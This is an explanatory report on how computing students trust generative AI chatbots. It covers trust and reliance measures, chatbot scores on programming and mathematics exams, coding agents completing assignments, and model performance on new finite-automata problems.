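# Student Trust in Generative AI for Programming and for Complex Analytical Tasks in Computing Education

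## What it means to trust a chatbot with coursework, and how tasks differ

Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that writes text and code in response to a request. Computing students use these chatbots for much of their coursework, along with coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which put the same kind of software inside a code editor. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites annual surveys of UK undergraduates in which the share using AI in some way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026.

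Some computing coursework is routine programming, meaning well-specified tasks of a familiar type, such as writing a function that sorts a list. Students can check the result by running the code. Other coursework is analytical. It requires a proof, a design judgement, several interdependent steps, or specialist knowledge, and often no quick test will show whether the answer is correct. A chatbot can be very accurate on routine tasks and much less accurate on analytical ones, though the gap depends on the model and when it was released. Whether students notice this difference and act on it affects their marks and what they learn. Researchers usually study this as trust, a term they adopted from earlier work on autopilots and factory controllers.

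### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust in Generative AI among Students* (Amoozadeh, Daniels and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definition for chatbots. Uncertainty is essential because a student who can see at a glance that an answer is right does not need to trust the chatbot.

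Reliance is the behaviour of using a tool's output, whatever the user feels about it. In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. That attitude shapes the user's intention to rely on the machine, but the user can act on the intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

Researchers define trust differently. The psychologist Moritz Körber, who published a questionnaire on trust in automation in 2019, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, which is close to an intention. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* lists eleven definitions from research on AI-assisted decisions. The most common, Lee and See's, accounted for only nine papers, about 11% of the total.

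Students' trust in a source of help can differ from their reliance on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because someone stuck at two in the morning had nobody else to ask. Relying on AI despite this low trust was reasonable. Other students in the group trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided their help for fear of looking incompetent.

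Eight volunteers describing their own habits can show that this happens, but not how often. Pal and colleagues go further and suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently, which is probably too strong as a general claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared), which makes a survey answer a weak guide to what a student will do.

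Trust in a tool is calibrated when it is high on tasks the tool usually gets right and low on tasks it often gets wrong. Overtrust means trusting the tool more than its accuracy on a task warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less than its accuracy warrants. Lee and See give an example of each from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours as the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

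Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, because it applies case by case: the user accepts the tool's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. The usual way to score it comes from Schemmer and colleagues, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Each person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Two ratios follow:

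- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who ignores it all scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores well on both, so neither ratio is much use alone.

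The method needs an answer key and a first attempt made without the tool. Students at home often skip the attempt, and much analytical work has no key. Hossain and Nawmi make this objection about essay writing, where there is no single recommendation to accept or reject and no signal of correctness to score that choice against. The objection applies about as well to a software design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adds that research on their validity across domains is still limited.

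### The six-item trust survey

Several studies of computing students measure trust with the same short questionnaire, which Amoozadeh and colleagues adapted for the purpose. Students rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In paraphrase:

| Item | Statement | What the student is rating |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | I trust what the system produces. | Trust in its answers |
| S2 | Its output matches that of a highly competent person. | Ability |
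| S3 | I understand how it behaves, so I know what it will do next time. | Predictability |
| S4 | I believe its output even when I am not sure it is correct. | Faith under uncertainty |
| S5 | I personally prefer to use such systems for my tasks. | Preference |
| S6 | Overall, I trust the system I use. | Trust in the tool as a whole |

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) replaced "the system" with "GitHub Copilot" in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) also uses six statements adapted from Körber, with students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan.

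The credit to Körber is only partly right. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists all 19 of Körber's final statements, and S2, S3, S4 and S5 are not among them. Those four are almost word for word from a scale that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000, where each belongs to a different group of five statements, on technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Evidence that Körber's questionnaire works therefore does not automatically apply to the six-item version, which has only one statement for each of these groups. The six-item version also has nothing like Körber's statement about whether the system can take over complicated tasks.

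S4 comes closest to trust as Lee and See define it, since it alone mentions being unsure. S5 could reflect convenience as easily as trust. A student might agree strongly with S3 because they have learned how the tool goes wrong. Averaging the six items obscures these differences. In the last of the three surveys by Shah and colleagues, the mean was 3.83 on S3 and 2.55 on S4, while the average of all six items was 3.16, which looks roughly neutral.

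The larger problem is that no item specifies a task. A student who would rate their trust in a chatbot as 5 on loops and 1 on proofs may well give "the system" a 3, and so may a student who would rate it 3 on both. The items therefore miss what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that follows the capabilities of each part of a system instead of the system as a whole. If the chatbot is good at loops and poor at proofs, the first student's trust is better calibrated, even though both students may have the same score. Researchers also can't classify a score of 3 as overtrust or undertrust until someone measures how accurate the tool is on the work in question.

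### How a student arrives at a judgement

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes how trust in an AI system forms, using a model called MATCH. Users cannot directly see a tool's actual ability, the intentions behind it, or whether its way of working suits their goal, so they rely on cues to these qualities. A cue may be the tool's output, information about how the tool produced it, or a feature of the interface. Shah and colleagues apply the model to Copilot, where the cues include the generated code and the list of files that Copilot used as context.

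The user then turns cues into a judgement through either systematic processing, which means careful checking, such as reading the code line by line and testing it, or heuristic processing, which means applying a rule of thumb. Liao and Sundar expect people to rely on rules of thumb when they lack the ability or motivation to check, and a student facing an unfamiliar proof the night before a deadline may lack both.

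Some rules of thumb are sound, but others are not, such as the assumption that a system that explains itself must be capable. Liao and Sundar also discuss the habit of judging an AI by whether it agrees with one's own opinion, which is tolerable in an expert but unreliable in a novice. In coursework, the risky rule is probably a different one, that a chatbot that got last week's exercises right will get this week's right too. This rule works well enough from one sorting exercise to the next but badly from a sorting exercise to a proof. Students get little warning of the difference, because a wrong proof can have the same confident tone and tidy notation as a correct one.

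MATCH covers trust as an attitude but does not cover reliance, and it concentrates on one user and one system. For code-generation tools, *It would work for me too* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended MATCH to include online communities, because developers also judge a tool by what other users report. Classmates presumably influence students in a similar way.

### Four things "complex" can mean

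Studies often contrast simple tasks with complex ones, but a task can be complex in at least four ways that do not always occur together.

Tasks differ in how many reasoning steps they require. Suppose a chatbot gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. A ten-step answer is then right 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60%. Real errors are not independent, and a chatbot may catch some of its own, so this only illustrates how a small error rate grows over many steps.

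Tasks also differ in unfamiliarity, meaning how far they are from the examples in the chatbot's training text. A task that is new to a student may still be close to those examples. Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, is new to a first-year student, but many versions of it have been published.

A task may also require specialist knowledge, such as facts from medicine, law or an area of computing that the course may never have taught. This can lead the chatbot to make mistakes and makes them harder for the student to spot. Lastly, a task may lack a quick way to check the answer. This doesn't necessarily make the chatbot less accurate, but its errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

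The ratings below are rough judgements for four typical assignments.

| Task | Reasoning steps | Unfamiliarity | Specialist knowledge | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting function | Few | Low | Low | Yes: run it on some lists |
| Running-time proof | Several, each resting on the last | Low for a textbook algorithm, high for a new one | Moderate: algorithm theory | No: someone has to read every line |
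| Change to a large code base | Many | Moderate to high | Moderate: how this program fits together | Partial: run the feature and the existing tests |
| Health-data application | Many | Moderate | High: medicine and privacy law | Partial: it can run smoothly and still be wrong |

Errors in a proof can be hard to spot. Merge sort splits a list of n items in half, sorts each half, and merges them in n operations, so its running time is T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n. A well-known false proof that this is linear, meaning at most cn for some fixed number c, starts by assuming T(n/2) ≤ cn/2. Then T(n) ≤ cn + n = (c + 1)n, which looks like the required result because it is a constant times n. Every line of algebra is correct, but the proof needed to reach cn with the same c, and the constant has grown by one. It grows by one again each time the list doubles, which is why the true answer is n log n. Timing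 the program would not settle the question, because log n grows so slowly that the measurements can look nearly linear.

The code-base row draws on an assignment that Shah and colleagues set at the University of California, San Diego. Students worked on IDLE, the simple editor that comes with Python, which has roughly 23,500 lines of code in 128 files. They had to add a command that takes the user from a function call to the function's definition, which requires only about 30 new lines. The hard part is finding where those lines belong, so ranking tasks by lines written would wrongly place this one next to the sorting function. IDLE's code is public, so a chatbot may have been trained on it. A company's private code would rate higher on unfamiliarity.

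One example of a health application is a program that flags high blood glucose. American laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre, while many other countries use millimoles per litre, and the two units differ by a factor of 18. A program that compares readings in millimoles per litre with a threshold of 126 milligrams per decilitre will run without an error and flag nobody. A student who does not know that both units exist has no reason to test for this mistake.

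### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot makes one error on 20 routine questions and eight on 20 analytical questions. A student who checks a wrong answer always finds the error and can correct it, except in the last column, where checks catch only half the errors in analytical answers.

| Student's habit | Answers checked | Errors passed on, perfect checks | Errors passed on, weaker analytical checks |
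|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Checks everything | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Checks only the analytical answers | 20 | 1 | 5 |

If checking an answer always reveals any error in it, a student who checks only the 20 analytical answers removes eight of the nine errors with half the work of checking all 40. A student who knows only that the chatbot is right 31 times in 40 overall, and so checks 20 answers at random, finds half the errors on average and passes on 4.5. The first student does better with the same effort only because they know where the errors are likely to be.

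Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A student who checks only analytical answers sensibly trusts the chatbot's routine work, but that trust can lead the student to accept a routine answer that is wrong.

Some checks also take longer than others. If running a routine program takes one minute and going through an analytical answer takes 15, checking 20 of each takes 320 minutes, and checking only the analytical answers takes 300. Skipping the routine checks saves very little time, so a careful student might as well do them. A busy student will be tempted to do only the routine checks, which takes 20 minutes but leaves all eight analytical errors in place.

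All of this depends on the check being able to catch errors. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a focus-group study of software engineering students, a participant who was asked about verification described giving the problem to a second AI model, which kept producing similar answers. If both models make the same mistakes, comparing their answers removes none of the nine errors.

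## Chatbots graded on real programming tests and exams

The worked example above assumed that a chatbot makes one error in 20 routine answers and eight in 20 analytical ones. Researchers can measure real error rates by giving a chatbot the tests that students take and marking its answers by the same rules. Such studies in 2023 and 2024 encouraged the view that chatbots are good at code and weak at analysis. By 2026 the gap on ordinary coursework was much smaller, and part of the remaining gap comes from how universities set and mark exams.

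### How the reputation arose

Even the early results only loosely fitted this view. *ChatGPT in the Classroom* (Joshi, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 645 questions. Most came from exams at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and the rest from an Indian entrance exam for postgraduate engineering and from LeetCode, a website for practising programming interview questions. ChatGPT answered 56.9% correctly. It scored 92.8% on one set of LeetCode problems but 39.5% on numerical questions, which makes it seem much better at coding than at calculation.

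In the same study, however, ChatGPT correctly answered only 14 of 26 coding questions (54%) in the university exams, compared with 19 of 25 design questions (76%). It also scored only 54% on a different set of LeetCode problems. Joshi and colleagues link the 92.8% score to a prompt that told ChatGPT to answer as a student preparing for interviews. But those problems also came from Blind 75, a list that many websites reproduce with solutions, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Because the prompt and the problems changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

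In *Can Students without Prior Knowledge Use ChatGPT to Answer Test Questions?*, Shoufan (2023) had computer engineering students use ChatGPT to answer old test questions on topics they had not yet studied. Shoufan compared their scores with those of earlier students who had taken the same questions as a quiz or exam. Averaged over all the questions, the ChatGPT users scored slightly lower, by 0.16 standard deviations, but on individual sets of questions they ranged from 2.55 standard deviations behind to 1.23 ahead. They did best at analysing code and answering conceptual questions, and worse at completing partly written code and at questions with images. Their results on writing code were inconsistent, so the overall pattern is close to the opposite of being good at code and weak at analysis.

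Scores depended heavily on the model. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Integrating generative AI into introductory programming classes*, GPT-4 scored 99.5% on an undergraduate computer science exam, up from the 78% that Codex, an older OpenAI model, had scored on it two years before.

The most detailed early evidence on analysis comes from Tel Aviv University. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on 200 questions from exams set between 2001 and 2018. The model versions date from the summer of 2024, so these results are also out of date. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 57% and Claude 62%, where random guessing would have scored 28%. On short questions without options, they scored 47% and 49%.

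Guessing probably explains the models' entire advantage on multiple-choice questions. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + 0.28(1 − k). Solving for k gives 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude, no better than their scores on the short questions.

Topic made more difference. Both models scored between 65% and 80% on arrays and linked lists, but only 34% to 40% on amortized analysis, which finds the average time per operation over a long sequence. Students and chatbots both have to consider the total time rather than just the slowest operation. For example, an array that doubles in size whenever it fills up must sometimes copy all its items, which makes that insertion slow. Over n insertions, the number of items copied is 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which stays below 2n, so the average time per insertion is constant.

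Both models also did badly on selection, which means finding an item by rank, such as the tenth-smallest, without sorting the whole list. But they scored 63% to 68% on general questions about running time, which are also analytical and were among their better topics, so their weakness was limited to certain kinds of analysis. The result for amortized analysis comes from 14 questions. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which leaves little room for a long derivation. Gabay and colleagues recommend that teachers keep using open-ended questions because models do worse on them, but they didn't test the models on the 175 open questions in their collection.

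### The University of Tartu tests

The fullest recent test of chatbots on a single programming course is *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026). It used a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia that teaches object-oriented programming, in which programs consist of objects that combine data with the code that works on it. The researchers tested the five chatbots that the course's students used most, according to a survey: the free versions of ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paid M365 Copilot, which Tartu students get through the university. M365 Copilot is Microsoft's general chatbot and a different product from GitHub Copilot.

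The course has two programming tests worth 16 points each. In each test, students have 105 minutes to write a complete program with several classes. The 33-point exam has 13 short questions worth two points each and a longer six-point question that requires explanations. The last point is for a declaration of honesty, and the chatbots' totals include it.

Lepp and Kaimre pasted in the tasks unchanged, in Estonian, and kept only the first answer. The instructor marked the answers using the course's normal scheme. Each chatbot completed three versions of each test and answered ten questions on each exam topic. Lepp and Kaimre had given the same tasks to ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft Copilot a year earlier, in *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* Both studies compared the chatbots with the same past students, 285 of whom took test 1. The table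 converts all scores to percentages.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 (100 with one line added) | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 89.4 |
| M365 Copilot | 66.7 (97.9 with one error fixed) | 100 | 89.4 |
| Students, mean | 91.3 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Students, median | 98.1 | 92.2 | 82.8 |
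| ChatGPT-3.5, 2025 study | 91.6 | 75.8 | 72.2 |
| Copilot, 2025 study | 99.1 | 92.9 | 82.2 |

ChatGPT's exam score rose from 23.82 points to 31.01, moving it from the bottom quarter of the students to the top quarter. The students averaged 26.9 points, and no chatbot reached the top tenth. Neither chatbot in the 2025 study ever answered a question about stacks correctly, but four of the five tested in 2026 got full marks on data structures.

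The rise overstates one year's progress, because the 2025 study used ChatGPT-3.5, a free model that was already old. The researchers also could not enter the exam's picture question in 2025, so ChatGPT scored zero on it. In 2026 it averaged 1.4 points on that question, about a fifth of the total gain of 7.19.

Comparing chatbots with the students' mean score makes the chatbots look somewhat better than they should. Any program that does not compile gets zero, and a few zeros pull the mean well below what a typical student scored. The median student got 98.1% on test 1, practically the same as ChatGPT.

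Most of the remaining conceptual errors involved interfaces and abstract classes. In Java, an interface is a list of methods that a class promises to provide, and an abstract class is an unfinished class that other classes complete. An abstract class can leave an interface's methods for those other classes to supply, but DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude answered that it must supply them all itself. Every chatbot also made mistakes about whether an interface can contain constants, which it can. Out of a total of eight points on the four questions about these topics, Gemini averaged 7.76, Claude 7.26, ChatGPT 7.13 and Copilot 6.63.

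The chatbots lost more points on questions with images. On a two-point question about what a graphics program draws, ChatGPT averaged 1.4, Claude 1.2, Copilot 1.0 and Gemini 0.8. They could often describe the correct picture but failed to pick it out from a screenshot of the options.

Some errors in the programs would be easy for a student to miss. In test 2, ChatGPT made certain methods public when the task implied they should be private, the same mistake it made the year before. In test 1, both ChatGPT and DeepSeek left out the required file encoding, which tells the program how to read letters such as õ. A program with either fault may still run correctly on the student's own computer, so the student also has to reread the task closely.

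### Are concepts harder for chatbots than whole programs?

Lepp and Kaimre note that most of the chatbots did better on complete programs than on short exam questions, and suggest that conceptual reasoning is harder for chatbots than writing correct code. There is reason to doubt this explanation. If chatbots had special trouble with concepts, their scores should have fallen further than the students' did from test 1 to the exam, but they fell less. The students' mean fell by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for ChatGPT, 6.2 for Claude, 6.9 for Gemini, 9.0 for DeepSeek, and 8.5 for Copilot if its one broken program counts as repaired.

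The result looks better for Lepp and Kaimre when measured by the relative increase in lost marks. ChatGPT lost 1.6% of the marks on test 1 and 6.0% on the exam, nearly four times as much, while the students' losses roughly doubled, from 8.7% to 18.5%. However, ratios are unstable when they start from such small numbers, and test 2 does not fit the pattern, since ChatGPT scored 93.8% on that programming test and 94.0% on the exam.

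The exam also differs from the tests in its format and marking. It includes the picture question, which accounts for about half of the marks Gemini lost. Without that question, Gemini would have scored 96.5%, Claude 96.0% and ChatGPT 95.5%. On a two-point question, a chatbot can lose a third or more of the marks for a single wrong option, whereas it loses very few for a small mistake in a long program, as long as the program compiles.

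Comparing concepts within the exam avoids most of these problems, because the questions share a format. The chatbots scored almost full marks on class hierarchies, events and data structures, but lower on interfaces and abstract classes. Yet test 1 requires an abstract class that implements an interface, and Gemini and Claude wrote those programs without an error. A student using a chatbot as a tutor therefore can't assume that it will explain a feature's rules correctly just because it has used the feature correctly.

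The study does not break down students' exam marks by topic, so it does not show whether students find interfaces just as hard. Research at Peking University suggests that problems that are hard for students are often hard for models too. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with 120 students on an eight-problem programming exam. The problems that more students solved were mostly the ones that more models solved, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Eight is a very small number of problems, and all were programming tasks. Still, when a chatbot scores lower on a harder exam, it makes sense to check first whether the students did too.

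### One missing import

Claude scored 0 out of 16 on one of its three programs for test 2 because it left out an import line, which tells the Java compiler where to find a ready-made library part such as a list. Without that line the program did not compile, and the course gives no marks for programs that don't compile. The program would otherwise have earned 16, and the zero lowered Claude's average for the test from 16 to 10.67. One of Copilot's programs for test 1 also failed to compile, because of misplaced quotation marks, and would otherwise have scored 15.

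Students face the same rule, so the zero is a fair mark, but marks are a poor measure of how useful the answer was and of which errors a student will miss. A student who tries to run Claude's program sees the error immediately, and most code editors will offer to add the missing line. The false statements about interfaces lost only a point or so, but nothing flags them, and students are not allowed to run code in the exam.

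Lepp and Kaimre ran each task only once, although a chatbot may answer the same task differently each time. Each test had three programs, so one program that scores zero removes a third of the possible score. That is how Claude tied for first on test 1 and came last on test 2. Across all five chatbots, two of 30 programs (7%) failed to compile. If the failures were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The study is good evidence that these chatbots usually write near-perfect programs for this course, but it has too few attempts to rank them or to show how often a student should expect a broken program.

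Using free versions and first answers has a similar effect. It shows what a student gets by pasting in a task and paying nothing, which is the right thing to measure when asking how far ordinary students should trust these tools. It does not show the best that AI could do in 2026, or what happens when a student pastes the error message back in and asks for a correction. Reusing the same tasks makes the two years comparable, but the newer models may have been trained on those tasks, since hundreds of students have seen them.

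### A comparison with undergraduate mathematics

Mathematics exams offer a comparison with a subject that routinely requires proof and multi-step reasoning. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) collected five GPT-4o answers to each of the 33 questions in all eight first-year mathematics exams at a British university in March 2025. They copied the answers out by hand and mixed them with the students' scripts so that the markers would not know which were which, a stronger design than Tartu's. GPT-4o averaged 71.1%, a first-class mark, and the 128 students averaged 69.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

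| Module | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 |

The students' averages differ by about 12 points between their best and worst modules, and ChatGPT's differ by 32. Unlike in the Peking exam, the students' results are little help in predicting ChatGPT's, and the amount of proof in a module is little help either. Real Analysis and Integration both demand rigorous proofs, but ChatGPT beat the students by 14 points in Real Analysis and trailed them by 13 in Integration. It lost marks in Integration mainly by assuming results that students normally learn in their third year. This is partly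 a mismatch with the course, since the researchers had given ChatGPT no lecture notes.

Walker and colleagues also sorted the questions by type. ChatGPT averaged 76% on routine procedures, 70% on justifying and interpreting, and 67% on applying knowledge in new situations. This order fits the view that ChatGPT is weak at analysis, but the gaps between types are small compared with the variation within each type.

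One of ChatGPT's failures resembles the false running-time proof described earlier. The question asked whether the 2 × 2 invertible matrices with positive determinant and positive trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) form a subgroup. They do not, because multiplying two of them can give a matrix outside the set. For example, a rotation by 60 degrees is in the set, since its determinant and trace are both 1, but applying it twice gives a rotation by 120 degrees, whose trace is −1. ChatGPT sometimes "proved" that the set is a subgroup. At other times it correctly answered that it is not, but confidently gave a counterexample that did not work, an error that a student who checked only the final answer would have missed.

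Walker and colleagues describe ChatGPT as remarkably consistent because its overall average had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, against 15.1 for students. Most of that consistency comes from averaging. The researchers built each simulated set of exams by combining separate answers to 33 questions, so good and bad answers largely cancelled out. Individual answers varied much more, with many earning full marks and the rest spread fairly evenly over the scale, so the steady average doesn't help a student who gets one answer to one problem.

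GPT-4o was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are, and newer models do better. The study's results are best read as a minimum for what chatbots can do with first-year mathematics.

### Upper-level courses in 2026

There are fewer results from more advanced courses, and the samples are small. In *WIP: Low Effort, High Grades?*, Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026) imitated a student who wants a good grade for no work. They gave six chatbots 24 real assignments from University of Illinois courses in introductory programming, numerical methods and algorithms, and submitted the answers unedited. All six chatbots scored 100% on writing code. They all averaged above 96% on algorithm design, which requires pseudocode and an argument that the method is correct. Scores were lowest on short conceptual questions in numerical methods, ranging from 87% for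 Claude Sonnet 4 to 97% for GPT-5-Thinking.

Every chatbot did slightly worse on short conceptual questions than on long design problems, which supports part of Lepp and Kaimre's reading. It also counts against the older view of analysis, because designing and justifying an algorithm is analytical work. However, the code and the algorithms each account for only four of the 24 assignments, and the chatbots lost some marks on conceptual questions for using methods the course had not taught.

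One of the six was GPT-4o, which had scored about 40% on amortized analysis at Tel Aviv but averaged 93% overall in Illinois. OpenAI updated the model between the two studies, but the studies also used different questions and marking schemes. The Tel Aviv study counted each multiple-choice answer as right or wrong, while the Illinois graders used a rubric for the algorithm problems. An accuracy figure applies only to the questions and marking scheme used, so a student can't assume it will hold in another course.

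An exam at the University of Texas at Austin was much harder for the chatbots. Wawdhane and Das (2026), in *Are LLMs Good For Quantum Software, Architecture, and System Design?*, gave six models an exam from their own course on quantum computing systems and marked the answers themselves. The models averaged 57 out of 100. The best, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 71. When the instructors gave it the relevant research papers, it scored 83, well above the four students who volunteered for comparison. All six models did poorly on fitting error-correcting codes to real hardware.

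The choice of version made a large difference on this exam. The fast, lightweight models averaged 49 and the advanced ones 66. Google's advanced Gemini model scored about twice as high as its lightweight one, which got 28. On the Tartu tests, the free versions already scored near the top of the scale, so a better model had little room to improve. On an exam like this one, how much students trust a chatbot should depend on which version they are using.

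*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) reports that AI tools can complete most of the assignments in an undergraduate AI course at the University of Washington Bothell without the student understanding any of it. In August 2026, a committee at MIT found that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, according to Higher Ed Dive. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* notes that this includes proofs as well as code. A credible solution can still be wrong, which matters to a student deciding whether to rely on a proof.

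### Agents that finish the whole assignment

All the scores so far, except those from the Peking exam, come from chatbots that got no feedback on whether their code worked. A coding agent can run its own code, read the error messages, open files and try again without the student's help. It would normally catch a missing import before submitting its answer.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models both in one turn and as agents on a standardized exam in office software, which they completed by writing code that edits documents. GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% in one turn and 68.8% as an agent, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 36.6% to 53.0%. The agents could run their code, but they also had more tools and more time, and any of these may have contributed to the gain. Nearly all of the agents' programs ran without errors but did not always do exactly what the task asked. They lost marks largely for details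 such as exact style names and colour values, much like the private methods and file encodings at Tartu.

Agents have also taken a complete exam designed to resist AI, as *Two Words, Ten Questions, and a Machine That Read the Source* (2026) describes. Anand, who teaches a data science course, wrote the ten questions, then Anand and a student each had an agent answer them without intervening. One agent scored 10 out of 10 after recovering from three wrong guesses, and the other missed one point because of an invalid access token. In an earlier post, *If a bot passes your exam, what are you teaching?*, Anand describes an agent solving one question from a different exam, for the data science course, in about six minutes for about 50 cents.

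The two full runs were on the same exam. In the earlier post, Anand instructed the agent to verify its solution by pressing a "Check" button on the exam page. An agent that can test its answers and try again has a large advantage, and few proof or software design assignments provide a similar way to check answers.

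## Chatbots tested on unfamiliar problems and specialist work

Most exam questions resemble published ones, so a chatbot may do well on them partly because it saw similar questions in training. A student with an unusual problem needs to know whether that accuracy carries over. A January 2026 study tested this by giving chatbots published problems about finite automata and new ones of the same kind.

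### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton is an imaginary machine that reads a string of symbols once, from left to right, and accepts or rejects it. It has a fixed number of states and begins in one of them. Each symbol moves it to exactly one next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state the designer marked as accepting. The strings it accepts make up its language.

For example, suppose an automaton should accept strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even", which is its accepting state. Each a switches it to the other state, and each b leaves it where it is. The string abaa takes it to odd, odd, even and odd, so it rejects the string. An automaton has no memory apart from its current state, so students mainly have to decide what the states need to record.

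In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2025 on 50 factual questions about automata, 90 construction problems from textbooks and university websites, and 180 new construction problems. They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, usually by combining several rules. They made the other 120 by generating random automata and converting each one into a regular expression, a formula for a set of strings. In these formulas, + means "or" and * means "repeat zero or more times".

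| Percentage correct | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Published construction problems | 84.2 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| New problems, direct prompt | 20.7 | 29.3 | 59.1 |
| New problems, told to think step by step | 16.7 | 23.3 | 51.9 |
| New problems, step by step with one example | 19.3 | 28.1 | 55.9 |
| New problems, prompts for four standard methods | 24.1 | 54.0 | Often timed out |

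With the direct prompt, scores on the new problems were 30 points lower for Grok, 56 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.1. Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models' success on published problems mainly reflects memorization. If so, a student who has watched a chatbot solve textbook exercises has learned little about how well it will solve original problems.

### A pair of languages worked by hand

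The study's main example is a pair of formal languages. The first contains the strings whose third-to-last symbol is a. The second contains the strings whose fourth-to-last symbol is a and in which bb never comes before an a. All three models solved the first, a standard exercise, but failed on the second.

Gemini's automaton for the second language wrongly accepted aaa and aabbaba. The string aaa has only three symbols, so it has no fourth-to-last symbol. The string aabbaba breaks both of the language's rules, because its fourth-to-last symbol is b and two more a's follow its bb.

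| String | Third-to-last | Fourth-to-last | bb before an a? | First language | Second language | Gemini's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaaa | a | a | No | Accept | Accept | Accepts |
| aaa | a | None | No | Accept | Reject | Accepts |
| aabbaba | a | b | Yes | Accept | Reject | Accepts |
| abbb | b | a | No | Reject | Accept | Rejects |

In every row, Gemini's automaton gives the right answer for the first language. The string aaa takes it through states q0, q2, q3 and q7, and aabbaba takes it through q0, q2, q3, q8, q10, q13, q12 and q9. Both q7 and q9 are accepting states. Once the automaton has read three symbols, each state represents one combination of the last three, and the automaton accepts when the first of those three is a. This is the rule for the first language, to which Gemini added only a dead end for strings that begin with bb.

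This wrong answer fits the memorization explanation, since it applies a familiar solution to an unfamiliar problem. The other two fit it less well because neither looks like a remembered answer to the first problem. Grok's automaton correctly tracks the last four symbols but enforces the ban on bb only at the start of a string, so it accepts abba. GPT-5.1's automaton rejects every string shorter than seven symbols, including aaaa, which is valid.

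### Were the new problems just harder?

Shelat and colleagues write that the two languages require similar reasoning, but the second takes considerably more work. The smallest automaton for the first has eight states, one for each combination of the last three symbols. The smallest for the second has 17 states, 13 for strings that do not yet contain bb and four for strings that do. The second would probably also be harder for a model that had never seen either problem.

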